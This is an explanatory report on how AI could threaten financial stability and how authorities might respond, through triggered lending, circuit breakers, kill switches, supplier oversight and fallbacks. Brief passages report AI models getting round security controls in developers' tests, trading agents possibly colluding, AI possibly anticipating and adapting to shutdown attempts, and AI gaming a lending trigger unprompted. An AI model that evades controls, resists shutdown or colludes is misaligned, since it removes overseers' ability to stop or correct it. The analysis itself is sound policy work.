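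The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint explanation of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 on 30 September, almost five months later. A fund company had wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price. High-frequency trading firms, which usually hold contracts only briefly, bought some of these and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though there were few lasting buyers.

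A five-second pause in trading ended the fall in futures, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system imposed the pause automatically, so no official had to understand the crash first. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling for several minutes.

Even the explanation that took five months was incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

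The investigation of the 2010 flash crash was slow partly because regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order for American shares and options. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, but the exchanges missed the first deadline in 2017 and replaced their contractor in 2019. Brokers started to report in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

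The database should make the next investigation much quicker, but it can't help anyone during a crash, because brokers have until 8 o'clock the next morning to send each day's records. It also leaves out futures, the market where the 2010 crash began. The SEC didn't design it to show which AI model was behind an order, which an investigator of herding would want to know first.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

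Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, for a total of roughly 85% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days before it failed in 2008, so Thursday's run on Silicon Valley Bank was about 25 times as fast in dollars per day.

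On Sunday evening, the American authorities promised to protect all the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending scheme for other banks. The weekend helped them, because worried customers of other banks couldn't easily move large sums before Monday. Payment systems that run day and night are gradually removing that pause.

| | Flash Crash | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
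| Most of the damage | About five minutes | About one day |
| First halt | Automatic, during the crash | Regulator closed the bank the next morning |
| Emergency support | None | Three days after the run began |
| Official explanation | Almost five months | Seven weeks |

Supervisors had been slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank's problems long before the rapid run on it in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its risks but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as all its capital. A faster response in March would not have fixed most of that problem.

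### Why two careful banks might run

A simple game with invented numbers shows the main idea behind the formal model of AI and crises that Danielsson and Uthemann built.

Suppose two banks have each lent £100 million to the same investment fund. Each can renew its loan ("stay") or demand its money back ("run"). If both stay, the fund can hold its investments until they pay off, and each bank gets £105 million. If only one runs, it gets its £100 million, but the fund has to sell investments cheaply to pay it, and the other bank gets £60 million. If both run, they share the proceeds of a hurried sale.

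| £ million | Bank B stays | Bank B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A stays | 105 each | A gets 60, B gets 100 |
| Bank A runs | A gets 100, B gets 60 | 80 each |

Bank A does better by staying if Bank B stays (105 against 100) and by running if Bank B runs (80 against 60). The same is true for Bank B, so there are two equilibria, in which neither bank could gain by changing its choice alone. The banks may both stay or both run, although each is £25 million worse off if both run than if both stay.

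Bank A therefore has to guess what Bank B will do. If Bank B stays with probability *p*, staying is worth 105*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 45*p* to Bank A on average, and running is worth 100*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 + 20*p*. Staying is at least as good as running only if *p* is at least 0.8. A bank that is 75% sure its rival will stay should run, even if it knows that the fund's investments are sound.

When people are in charge, one bank's treasurer might decide on Thursday and another on Monday, which would give the central bank a weekend to telephone them both. If AI systems estimate *p* from the same data in the same way, bad news could lower every estimate from 0.82 to 0.78 at once, and the systems would all run within minutes. But news that raises the estimates from 0.78 to 0.82 would end the panic just as quickly. The two economists think AI could stabilise the financial system if authorities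 engage with it.

### Lending that starts automatically

In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann recommend triggered facilities, which are central bank lending or purchase schemes that start automatically when a preset condition is met. Central banks prefer to decide case by case, but the two economists fear this may be too slow when AI systems are reacting to each other.

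Suppose the central bank guarantees that a bank left alone with the fund will get at least £90 million. Bank A still does better by staying if Bank B stays (105 against 100), and now also if Bank B runs (90 against 80), so it no longer matters what Bank A thinks Bank B will do. Both stay, and the central bank pays nothing. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with interest rates, which markets usually keep close to the announced level because they know the central bank can step in.

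A smaller guarantee would help too. With a £75 million guarantee, staying would pay if *p* were at least 0.5 instead of 0.8. The promise doesn't have to be perfectly credible either. If Bank A thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will cancel the £90 million guarantee at the last moment and leave it with £60 million, it expects £84 million from staying alone, which is still more than £80 million. Staying alone is worth less than £80 million only if the chance of cancellation exceeds one third. Officials could therefore keep a power to stop the facility, as long as banks expected them to use it rarely.

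The result is worse if the fund's investments have really lost value. Suppose both banks would get only £95 million by staying. Each would then rather run and take £100 million while the other stays. With the guarantee in place, one runs and the other stays, and the central bank pays £30 million to raise the remaining bank's payout from £60 million to £90 million. The central bank has stopped half the run, but it has also paid for a bad investment. A trigger based only on falling prices would respond the same way to this case and to a panic.

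### What could go wrong with a trigger

The obvious objection to a guarantee is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose the banks could lend to a riskier fund that pays £108 million if both stay but only £40 million to a bank that stays alone. Without a guarantee, a bank has to weigh the extra £3 million against the risk of a larger loss. With a guarantee, a bank left alone gets £90 million from either fund, so the riskier one looks better, and the central bank's possible bill rises from £30 million to £50 million.

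Danielsson and Uthemann reply that a well-designed rule prevents the run, so nobody has to use the facility and moral hazard stays low. Their argument is convincing on how often the central bank would pay, but less so on how banks would invest between crises, knowing that the facility exists. The central bank would have to limit those investments or charge for the protection, and banks would then look for gaps in those rules too.

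Firms could also set off the trigger on purpose. For example, a central bank might promise to buy a certain bond at £90 once the market price falls to that level. A fund wants to sell £5 billion of these bonds, far more than the market could absorb at the current price of £91. It quickly sells a small amount to push the price down to £90, then sells the rest to the central bank. AI might be good at finding such strategies, possibly without the fund's managers asking for them.

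A central bank can make the trick less profitable by lending against the bonds instead of buying them. The fund would then have to repay the loan and bear any further losses on the bonds. The trigger could also depend on an average price over an hour, which is more expensive to manipulate than a single price, but would have been too slow to help in the 2010 flash crash. The two economists don't think secrecy is necessary, since a published rule can discourage bad behaviour, though they accept that a badly designed one would encourage funds to game it.

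False triggers are a separate risk. If a facility had bought shares after a 7% fall in May 2010, it would have intervened in a crash that ended by itself within half an hour, and the central bank might have made a profit. A false trigger would be much more expensive if the fall reflected bad news about the companies, because the price wouldn't recover and the public would own shares that investors had wanted to sell.

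Authorities would also give up some discretion, because someone has to decide in advance which firms and assets a trigger covers. That is difficult if each crisis differs from the last, as the economists themselves believe. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply after a tax-cutting budget, and pension funds that had borrowed to invest in those bonds had to sell more of them. The Bank of England stepped in five days after the budget and bought about £19 billion of bonds. A trigger written a year earlier to protect banks would probably have missed the pension funds.

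The Bank has since set up a scheme that can lend to insurers and pension funds in a similar crisis. Officials still decide when to open it, but setting the terms and signing firms up beforehand removes much of the delay. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that such preparation may matter more than automation. The Federal Reserve already had a permanent facility for lending to banks, but Silicon Valley Bank had placed too little collateral there, and its staff were still trying to move more on the Thursday night before it failed. Automating the loan would not have removed this problem, because the bank would have needed the same collateral.

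### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. The first two apply only before 3:25 pm. The Flash Crash of 2010 didn't trigger the rules then in force, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow and a fall of that size didn't halt trading after 2:30 pm.

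Circuit breakers cost the public far less than triggered lending and leave decisions to people, but they also do less. If the two banks in the example had to wait 15 minutes, they would then face the same choice with the same numbers. The pause helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as a buyer turning up or the central bank promising to lend. In March 2020, American circuit breakers halted the market four times in eight trading days, and prices kept falling until after the Federal Reserve had announced much larger support.

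Thresholds can also bring selling forward. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Many investors seem to have sold early for fear of being locked in. The regulator dropped the rule after four days. AI traders could probably react to a known threshold in the same way, but faster. A facility triggered by a threshold discourages early selling only if its terms make waiting safe.

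In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A whole market can usually close for 15 minutes without much harm, but nobody can be sure how it would run without one important firm's AI. She also asked whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For instance, an agent might have to sell more slowly when the market is falling. But its owner would lose money whenever rivals' agents sold first, so the rule would need to apply to every firm's agents.

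A sensible approach would probably be an automatic pause for the first few minutes, followed by lending on prepared terms over the next few hours if a person approves it. Fully automatic lending makes most sense where the collateral is very safe, such as short-term government bonds, because a mistake would cost little.

### Whether AI agents herd or keep calm

How much of this is necessary depends on how AI agents behave under stress. The best experiment so far, in *Ex Machina* by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that two kinds of agent behave quite differently. It put AI investors into a simulated mutual fund, where each had to decide whether to redeem its shares early or stay invested. Early redemptions hurt those who stayed, much as in the game with two banks.

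Some of the investors used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in Dou and colleagues' trading simulations. When the fund's investment could default, these investors redeemed too often, even when the fund was in good shape and staying would have paid better. After a rare default, they avoided staying in the fund, much as the trading algorithms avoided large trades after an unlucky loss. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after someone who gets burned once and avoids stoves from then on.

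The other investors were large language models, which reasoned about the likely results instead of learning from repeated play. The risk of default barely affected them when the average return was the same. They all redeemed when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. In between, where theory allows either a full run or no run, identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed.

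This is partial evidence that language models would stay calm in a crisis. It agrees with the earlier experiments in which they produced weaker bubbles than people, and it counts against the idea that copies of one model must act alike. But partial redemptions are hard for an authority to predict. The models also acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's condition instead of the exact figure. They then redeemed when their signals fell below roughly the same level, as theory predicts. Real investors usually have inexact information, so this version may be closer to an actual market.

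The experiment is also relevant to triggered facilities, though the researchers didn't test one. A language model could read about a new guarantee and take it into account the same morning. A Q-learning agent that learns only from its own past results wouldn't respond to the guarantee until several payouts had affected those results. A central bank counting on the announcement to prevent a run would therefore need to know which kind of agent was making the decisions.

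None of the agents managed real money, and trading firms may use methods more sophisticated than Q-learning. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced a larger test, now under way with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The project will look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike, but it hasn't published results.

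### What the Bank of England's committee has said

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If it did see a worrying risk, he said, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. That approach would work for a risk that builds up over months but would be too slow for one that develops in an afternoon.

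In April 2026 Breeden told MPs that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By September, the Committee was responding to actual incidents, which had occurred in AI companies' tests rather than in trading. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that AI models had behaved unexpectedly, such as by getting round security controls, and that the Committee thought this strengthened the case for firms to prepare for cyber and operational problems.

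The November report gave more detail on what agents might do together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the Committee warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. If a million customers each had an agent that moved their savings when a bank looked shaky, the bank could face a run like Silicon Valley Bank's even if none of them had read the news. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which might slow such a run.

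Hall, too, was more worried by then. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers. Business Quarter adds that the Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The Committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents. These warnings are about what the technology may do in future, and the Committee hasn't pointed to a market fall that AI agents caused.

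### Rehearsing a crisis with everyone in it

The Bank of England has a method for studying how firms' reactions combine. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms considered the same hypothetical ten days of severe market stress. They told the Bank what they would buy, sell and borrow, then answered again after the Bank had worked out the combined effect on markets.

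The exercise exposed plans that made sense for each firm alone but couldn't all work together. For example, some funds expected to borrow more from their banks in the crisis than the banks planned to lend. An ordinary stress test of a single bank or fund would have missed this mismatch. The Bank took about 17 months to examine a hypothetical ten-day crisis, from the start of the exercise in June 2023 to the final report in November 2024.

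The simulation also relied on what people said they would do, and probably few of them were planning around AI agents. Breeden says AI makes this kind of simulation more important and should change how central banks run it. Firms could connect the agents they actually use to a simulated market and let them trade through the ten days. The Bank could then run the scenario hundreds of times with different shocks, or with half the firms switched to another supplier's model, and see how often prices spiral.

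The officials who would decide on emergency lending should take part as well. The Bank could run some of the simulations in real time, give these officials only the information they would have in a crisis, and record how long they take to decide. If they need three hours and the simulated market usually fails in 40 minutes, the Bank would have a good reason to prepare an automatic response for that market. If the market takes two days to fail, the Bank could leave the decision with its officials.

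## Whether an essential AI system can be stopped or replaced

Officials who decide quickly to halt an AI system also need to know that halting it will do less harm than leaving it on. Halting a trading algorithm usually does less harm, and the law already requires firms to have a way to stop their algorithms.

### Stop controls for trading algorithms

Since 2018, EU law has required every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", a control that immediately cancels its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. Exchanges must have a similar control so they can cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't. In the United States, an SEC rule from 2010 requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset limits on credit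 or capital.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because its controls didn't stop a faulty program. Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders set it off. The function kept sending orders because it did not track which ones exchanges had already filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares.

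The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no automatic limit on its total position and no adequate procedure for such an incident. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they built up evenly, a control that stopped all trading after five minutes would have limited them to around $50 million. It wouldn't have undone the trades already made. By the end, Knight's trades had left it with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. Investors had to rescue the company within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

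Halting Knight's trading would have done little harm to anyone else, because customers could send their orders to other brokers, and Knight told them to do so that day. Halting isn't always this harmless, so the EU rules also require firms to be able to shut their algorithms down without creating disorderly trading.

### When the switch does more harm than the system

Danielsson argues in his December 2025 slides that kill switches will fail once services depend on AI. If a bank's payments run on AI, turning off the AI also stops the payments, which may cause more disruption than the original fault. He adds that AI systems at different institutions interact, so stopping one affects the others. For example, if one bank shuts down its cash system, other banks' systems may detect the missing payments and hold back their own.

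The argument is sound for a system with no substitute, which is what firms would end up with if they came to depend on AI without noticing. But it isn't a reason to give up on off switches, because a firm can decide in advance to keep a substitute.

Danielsson also warns that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. This is more speculative, though AI models have bypassed security controls in their developers' tests. A bank can reduce the risk by putting the off switch where the AI can't reach it, for example in the payment system that checks an agent's password.

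Shared services are harder to stop. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that shutting down one shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once, according to UK Finance, the trade association for British banks. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, says a national shutdown order may reach only part of a system whose model or backup is in another country. It recommends "layered containment", which depends on firms knowing which services rely on which models.

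A bank could stop an AI system in stages. It might first take away an agent's power to make payments but let it keep recommending them, then return to last month's version, and switch everything off only if that fails. Knight's staff made matters worse by going back to an older version, so a bank should rehearse that step too. If a supplier hosts the model, last month's version may no longer exist.

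### A payments-fraud system without its AI

Suppose a British bank sends 2 million transfers a day, of which about 1,000 are fraudulent, averaging £500 each. An AI system checks every transfer before it leaves and holds 4,000 for the bank's 40 fraud staff, who each review 100 a day. Those 4,000 include 800 of the frauds, so the bank normally lets through the other 200, worth £100,000 a day.

On Monday morning the bank discovers that someone has tampered with the AI, and switches it off. Without a fallback, the bank must either make every payment unchecked or hold them all. The table covers a case where criminals notice that the AI is off and attempted fraud doubles every day from Tuesday.

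| Time without the AI | If the bank pays everything | If the bank holds everything |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | £37,500 of fraud | 150,000 transfers wait, including wages and house purchases |
| First day | £500,000 of fraud | 2 million transfers wait |
| Monday to Friday | £15.5 million of fraud | 10 million transfers wait, most of them past the legal deadline |

For the first hour, and probably the first day, the bank should keep making transfers. It can't lawfully hold them all for long. A British bank must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, and it can take up to four business days only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Without the AI, it has little basis for identifying suspicious transfers.

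By Wednesday the bank needs another way to choose which transfers to check. Suppose 100,000 transfers a day go to someone the customer has never paid before. Checking them all would take 1,000 staff, and the bank has 40. Those 40 could manage if the bank held only first payments above £1,000 and there were 4,000 of these a day. If they caught 150 frauds averaging £2,000, they would stop £300,000 of the £500,000 that criminals try to steal on a normal day. Criminals would soon learn to stay below £1,000, so the bank would also need a daily limit on payments to new recipients.

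This fallback is simple, but the bank has to build it beforehand. The software that holds payments must work without the AI, and someone must update the £1,000 threshold as customers' habits change. Staff need practice judging payments without a risk score, and the bank needs to decide which urgent payments to exempt.

In *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, a speech she gave as a member of the Financial Policy Committee, Oakes counts payments, lending and insurance among the "vital services" the committee wants to protect. British rules already make banks set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest disruption they could accept. This gives supervisors a practical test of whether an AI system is essential. If a bank can tolerate one day without proper fraud checks, the AI isn't essential if the bank can start its fallback in an hour, but it is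 if staff would need three weeks to rebuild the old rule.

### Which suppliers authorities oversee directly

A bank may also lose its fraud system because a supplier fails. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) reports ECB data in which about a fifth of significant incidents at banks from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 were traced to outside suppliers. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, gives a higher share from the first annual report by EU regulators. Realtid's *FI* reports that Sweden's supervisor linked 48.7% of serious IT incidents at financial firms to suppliers. These figures cover different firms and periods, and a link to a supplier doesn't always mean the supplier caused the incident. The figures also cover IT in general, so they don't measure how often AI services fail.

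The Swedish supervisor found that some firms had inadequate controls over outsourced services whose interruption could have serious consequences and whose suppliers were hard to replace. Neither the firm nor the supervisor could safely stop such a service.

The EU and Britain have both given authorities direct powers over the most important suppliers. The EU's law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their IT contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national supervisors, used these registers to decide which suppliers to designate as critical. The authorities consider how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers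 use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

In Britain, a regulator usually recommends a supplier for designation, and the Treasury then consults the supplier and decides. This takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring the risk since 2017, according to HM Treasury (2024), but the first designations took effect only in July 2026.

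| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Number designated | 19, as of July 2026 | 9, as of November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three, plus Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Demand information, make rules for the supplier and enforce them |

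Britain designated its latest five critical third parties on 17 November. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the total number to remain small, and that oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector. Designated suppliers must manage risks to those services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

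Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop AI models too, but the authorities designated their cloud businesses. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows.

Leaving the AI developers out is defensible while most firms use their models for office work, even though a few developers supply much of the market. It still leaves a gap when firms use a model through a designated cloud company, as many do. The cloud company's overseers can check that the service keeps running, but they have no direct say if the developer changes or withdraws the model.

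EU regulators can fine a supplier daily for withholding information, but the supplier can decline to follow their recommendations if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. British regulators can ultimately restrict or ban a supplier's services to financial firms. These powers have the same flaw as other kill switches, because banning a cloud company that runs forty banks' payments would stop those payments. An authority could credibly threaten a ban only if the banks had another supplier to switch to.

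American suppliers are also harder to control from Europe, even when the list includes their EU subsidiaries, according to Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). The EU authorities' own team is small, with about 30 supervisors who work with national staff (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). British regulators are still deciding how to recover their oversight costs and have asked for views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

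### Outages that hit banks and authorities together

Designation doesn't prevent outages. According to Milliken and Seers, the Bank of England's November 2026 report cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on one provider of critical software. The brief reference doesn't show how long banks were affected or whether any AI system failed.

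On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services interrupted online services at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and at HMRC, Britain's tax authority. A month later, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT unavailable to many users. The EU published its list of critical suppliers that same day, and Cloudflare wasn't on it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities could reach such companies indirectly, by examining how designated suppliers choose their subcontractors.

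The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that public authorities, like private firms, rely heavily on a small group of suppliers. About half of the regulators in Cambridge's survey used OpenAI's models, and Danielsson expects authorities to outsource more of their AI.

Suppose a bank's system and its supervisor's system are each unavailable 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. If they always fail together because they use the same supplier, both are down for almost nine hours a year, when the supervisor would most need to know what was happening at the bank.

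Sharing a supplier with banks also makes it harder for an authority to be strict. For example, a central bank that runs its own monitoring on a cloud service has a reason to hesitate before telling banks to stop using that service. The central bank could at least keep its crisis tools elsewhere, including its contact lists, recent data on banks' cash, and the system that makes emergency loans.

### Losing access to a model that still works

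Users can also lose access to a model that works properly. In February 2026, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their military use. Within days, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said they were ending their use of Anthropic's products. The housing agency's director said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies it supervises, would do the same. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

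The housing agency and the firms it oversees were therefore giving up the same supplier at the same time, for a reason unrelated to finance. None of them seems to have reported serious disruption, which suggests that the models weren't yet essential there. A technical backup at the same supplier would not have helped, because the order covered the supplier itself.

Developers also routinely withdraw models. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, though companies could still use them through its API. Two weeks is enough for someone who uses a model to draft letters, but a bank that has to test a new model on a year of loan decisions would probably need longer.

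Updates can have a similar effect, and members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium noted in February that firms may have little control over them. If an update makes a fraud filter miss a new kind of fraud, the bank loses protection even though the supplier's service is running normally.

### What each fallback costs

Banks and authorities can prepare for these failures in several ways, none of which covers all of them.

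| Fallback | Main cost | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested exit plan | Staff time and a trial move | A supplier gives notice or slowly gets worse | Moving can take months |
| Second supplier, already in use | Another contract, more testing | The main supplier suddenly fails | Both may use the same cloud or model |
| Open-weight model on own computers | Hardware and engineers | A developer withdraws or changes a model | It may be less capable, and the user has to maintain it |
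| Domestic supplier | Often a higher price or a weaker model | A foreign government cuts off access | It can still fail, and may need foreign chips |
| Manual fallback with drills | Staff time and slower service | Any system fails and volumes can be cut | People can't handle the full volume |

EU firms must already have exit strategies for IT services that support critical functions. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* reports that guidelines from September 2026 keep a similar duty for firms that use suppliers for other services. But only a minority of firms in the British survey had tested their cloud exit plans, and even a successful test by one bank may be misleading. If thirty banks plan to move to the same alternative supplier, and it has room for five, most of the plans will fail if all the banks need them at once. A supervisor can discover this by comparing the plans, which no bank can do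 by itself.

A bank can switch to a second supplier much faster if it already sends that supplier some of its work. Form3, one of the newly designated British companies, says it runs its payment services on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. A bank that wants the same protection for its AI has to check which model and cloud each product uses.

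A backup supplier may also lack the capacity to take over. Suppose the bank with the fraud system normally sends a tenth of its transfers to a second supplier. If the main supplier fails, the second has to handle ten times as many transfers from this bank, perhaps on the same morning that other banks ask it to do the same for them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't take back a copy or change it without the user's knowledge, so it is the best protection against a sudden withdrawal. But the user must then run it securely. Eight engineers at £150,000 each would cost £1.2 million a year, before hardware. A bank that runs the model on rented cloud computers also still depends on the cloud provider. For fraud checks, a bank may not need a language model, and a smaller conventional model trained on its own payments would be cheaper to keep ready.

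A domestic supplier makes the most sense for authorities, because they hold confidential data and may need their systems during a dispute with the country that makes the best models. In many countries, though, that supplier would have to run an open-weight model from abroad.

Manual drills are probably the best place for most banks to start. If a day of a fraud worker's time costs £250, a one-day drill for all 40 workers costs £10,000. The drill would quickly show whether the £1,000 rule still picks out a manageable number of transfers and whether staff can judge them. But it can't prepare 40 people to do the work of 1,000, so the bank also has to practise reducing the volume of transfers.

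The case for also paying for a second supplier depends partly on how good the bank's cheap fallback is. Suppose the second supplier costs £1.5 million a year. Without any fallback, five days without the AI would cost about £15 million more than a normal week, so the second supplier would pay for itself if such a failure happened more than once in ten years. With the simple rule, the bank would lose about £200,000 a day instead of the usual £100,000, if criminals didn't increase their attempts. Five days would then cost only £500,000 extra, and the bank would have little financial reason to buy the better protection.

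That calculation leaves out the customers whose payments are late and the chance that many banks lose the same supplier together. A supervisor could reasonably require a second supplier for systems where these risks are large, and accept a simple rule and regular drills for the rest. Before ordering a bank to switch off its AI, she would then have a much better idea of what its customers could do the next morning.

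## What staffing and methods would have to change

Supervisors who require drills and backup suppliers need staff and time to check that banks comply. American banking history provides fairly good evidence of what happens when supervisors are short of both.

### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

Thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, are American lenders that traditionally took deposits and made home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Texas, Arkansas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of the 11 who stayed were supervisors who visited thrifts, and they had almost 500 to cover between them.

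Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. The office moved to be near a better airport, not because local thrifts were in trouble, and the rules stayed the same. The two economists compared thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. (The figures here come from Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft.)

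The thrifts that lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than other thrifts. By the end of 1985 the difference was over 7 points. They also grew 15% to 21% more. A typical thrift with $100 million of assets had about $3.5 million of capital at the time, so losing half of an extra $7 million invested in risky property would have eliminated its capital.

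At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the build-up of risky investments stopped. The economists estimate that the lack of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough, but the main result seems solid. Swings in the oil price are unlikely to explain it, because thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change.

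Few authorities will ever lose almost all their supervisors at once, so two studies of more ordinary differences in supervision are a better guide to the value of an extra hour of supervisors' time.

### What an extra hour of supervision buys

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks spend more time on the largest banks in their district. A medium-sized bank therefore gets extra attention if the others in its district are small. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that weren't among the largest in theirs. The banks that got more attention had 15% to 25% fewer problem loans as a share of lending, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

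Hirtle and colleagues couldn't observe how good the supervision was or which actions made the difference. They also can't fully rule out that being the biggest bank in a region makes a bank safer for some reason other than supervision.

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used Federal Reserve records of working hours to model how supervisors divide their time. They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of failing, or of getting a failing grade from supervisors, in the next year from 5.3% to about 3%. For banks that already had the worst grades, the estimated drop is 8 percentage points. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2007–09 crisis. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during and just after the crisis if the Federal Reserve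 had employed as many supervisory staff in 2007 as it did in 2014.

They also found that moving examiners' hours from small banks to large ones after 2008 raised risk at the small banks by more than it lowered risk at the large ones. An authority that takes examiners off ordinary banks to form an AI team should expect risk at those banks to rise too.

### Whether AI could replace lost hours

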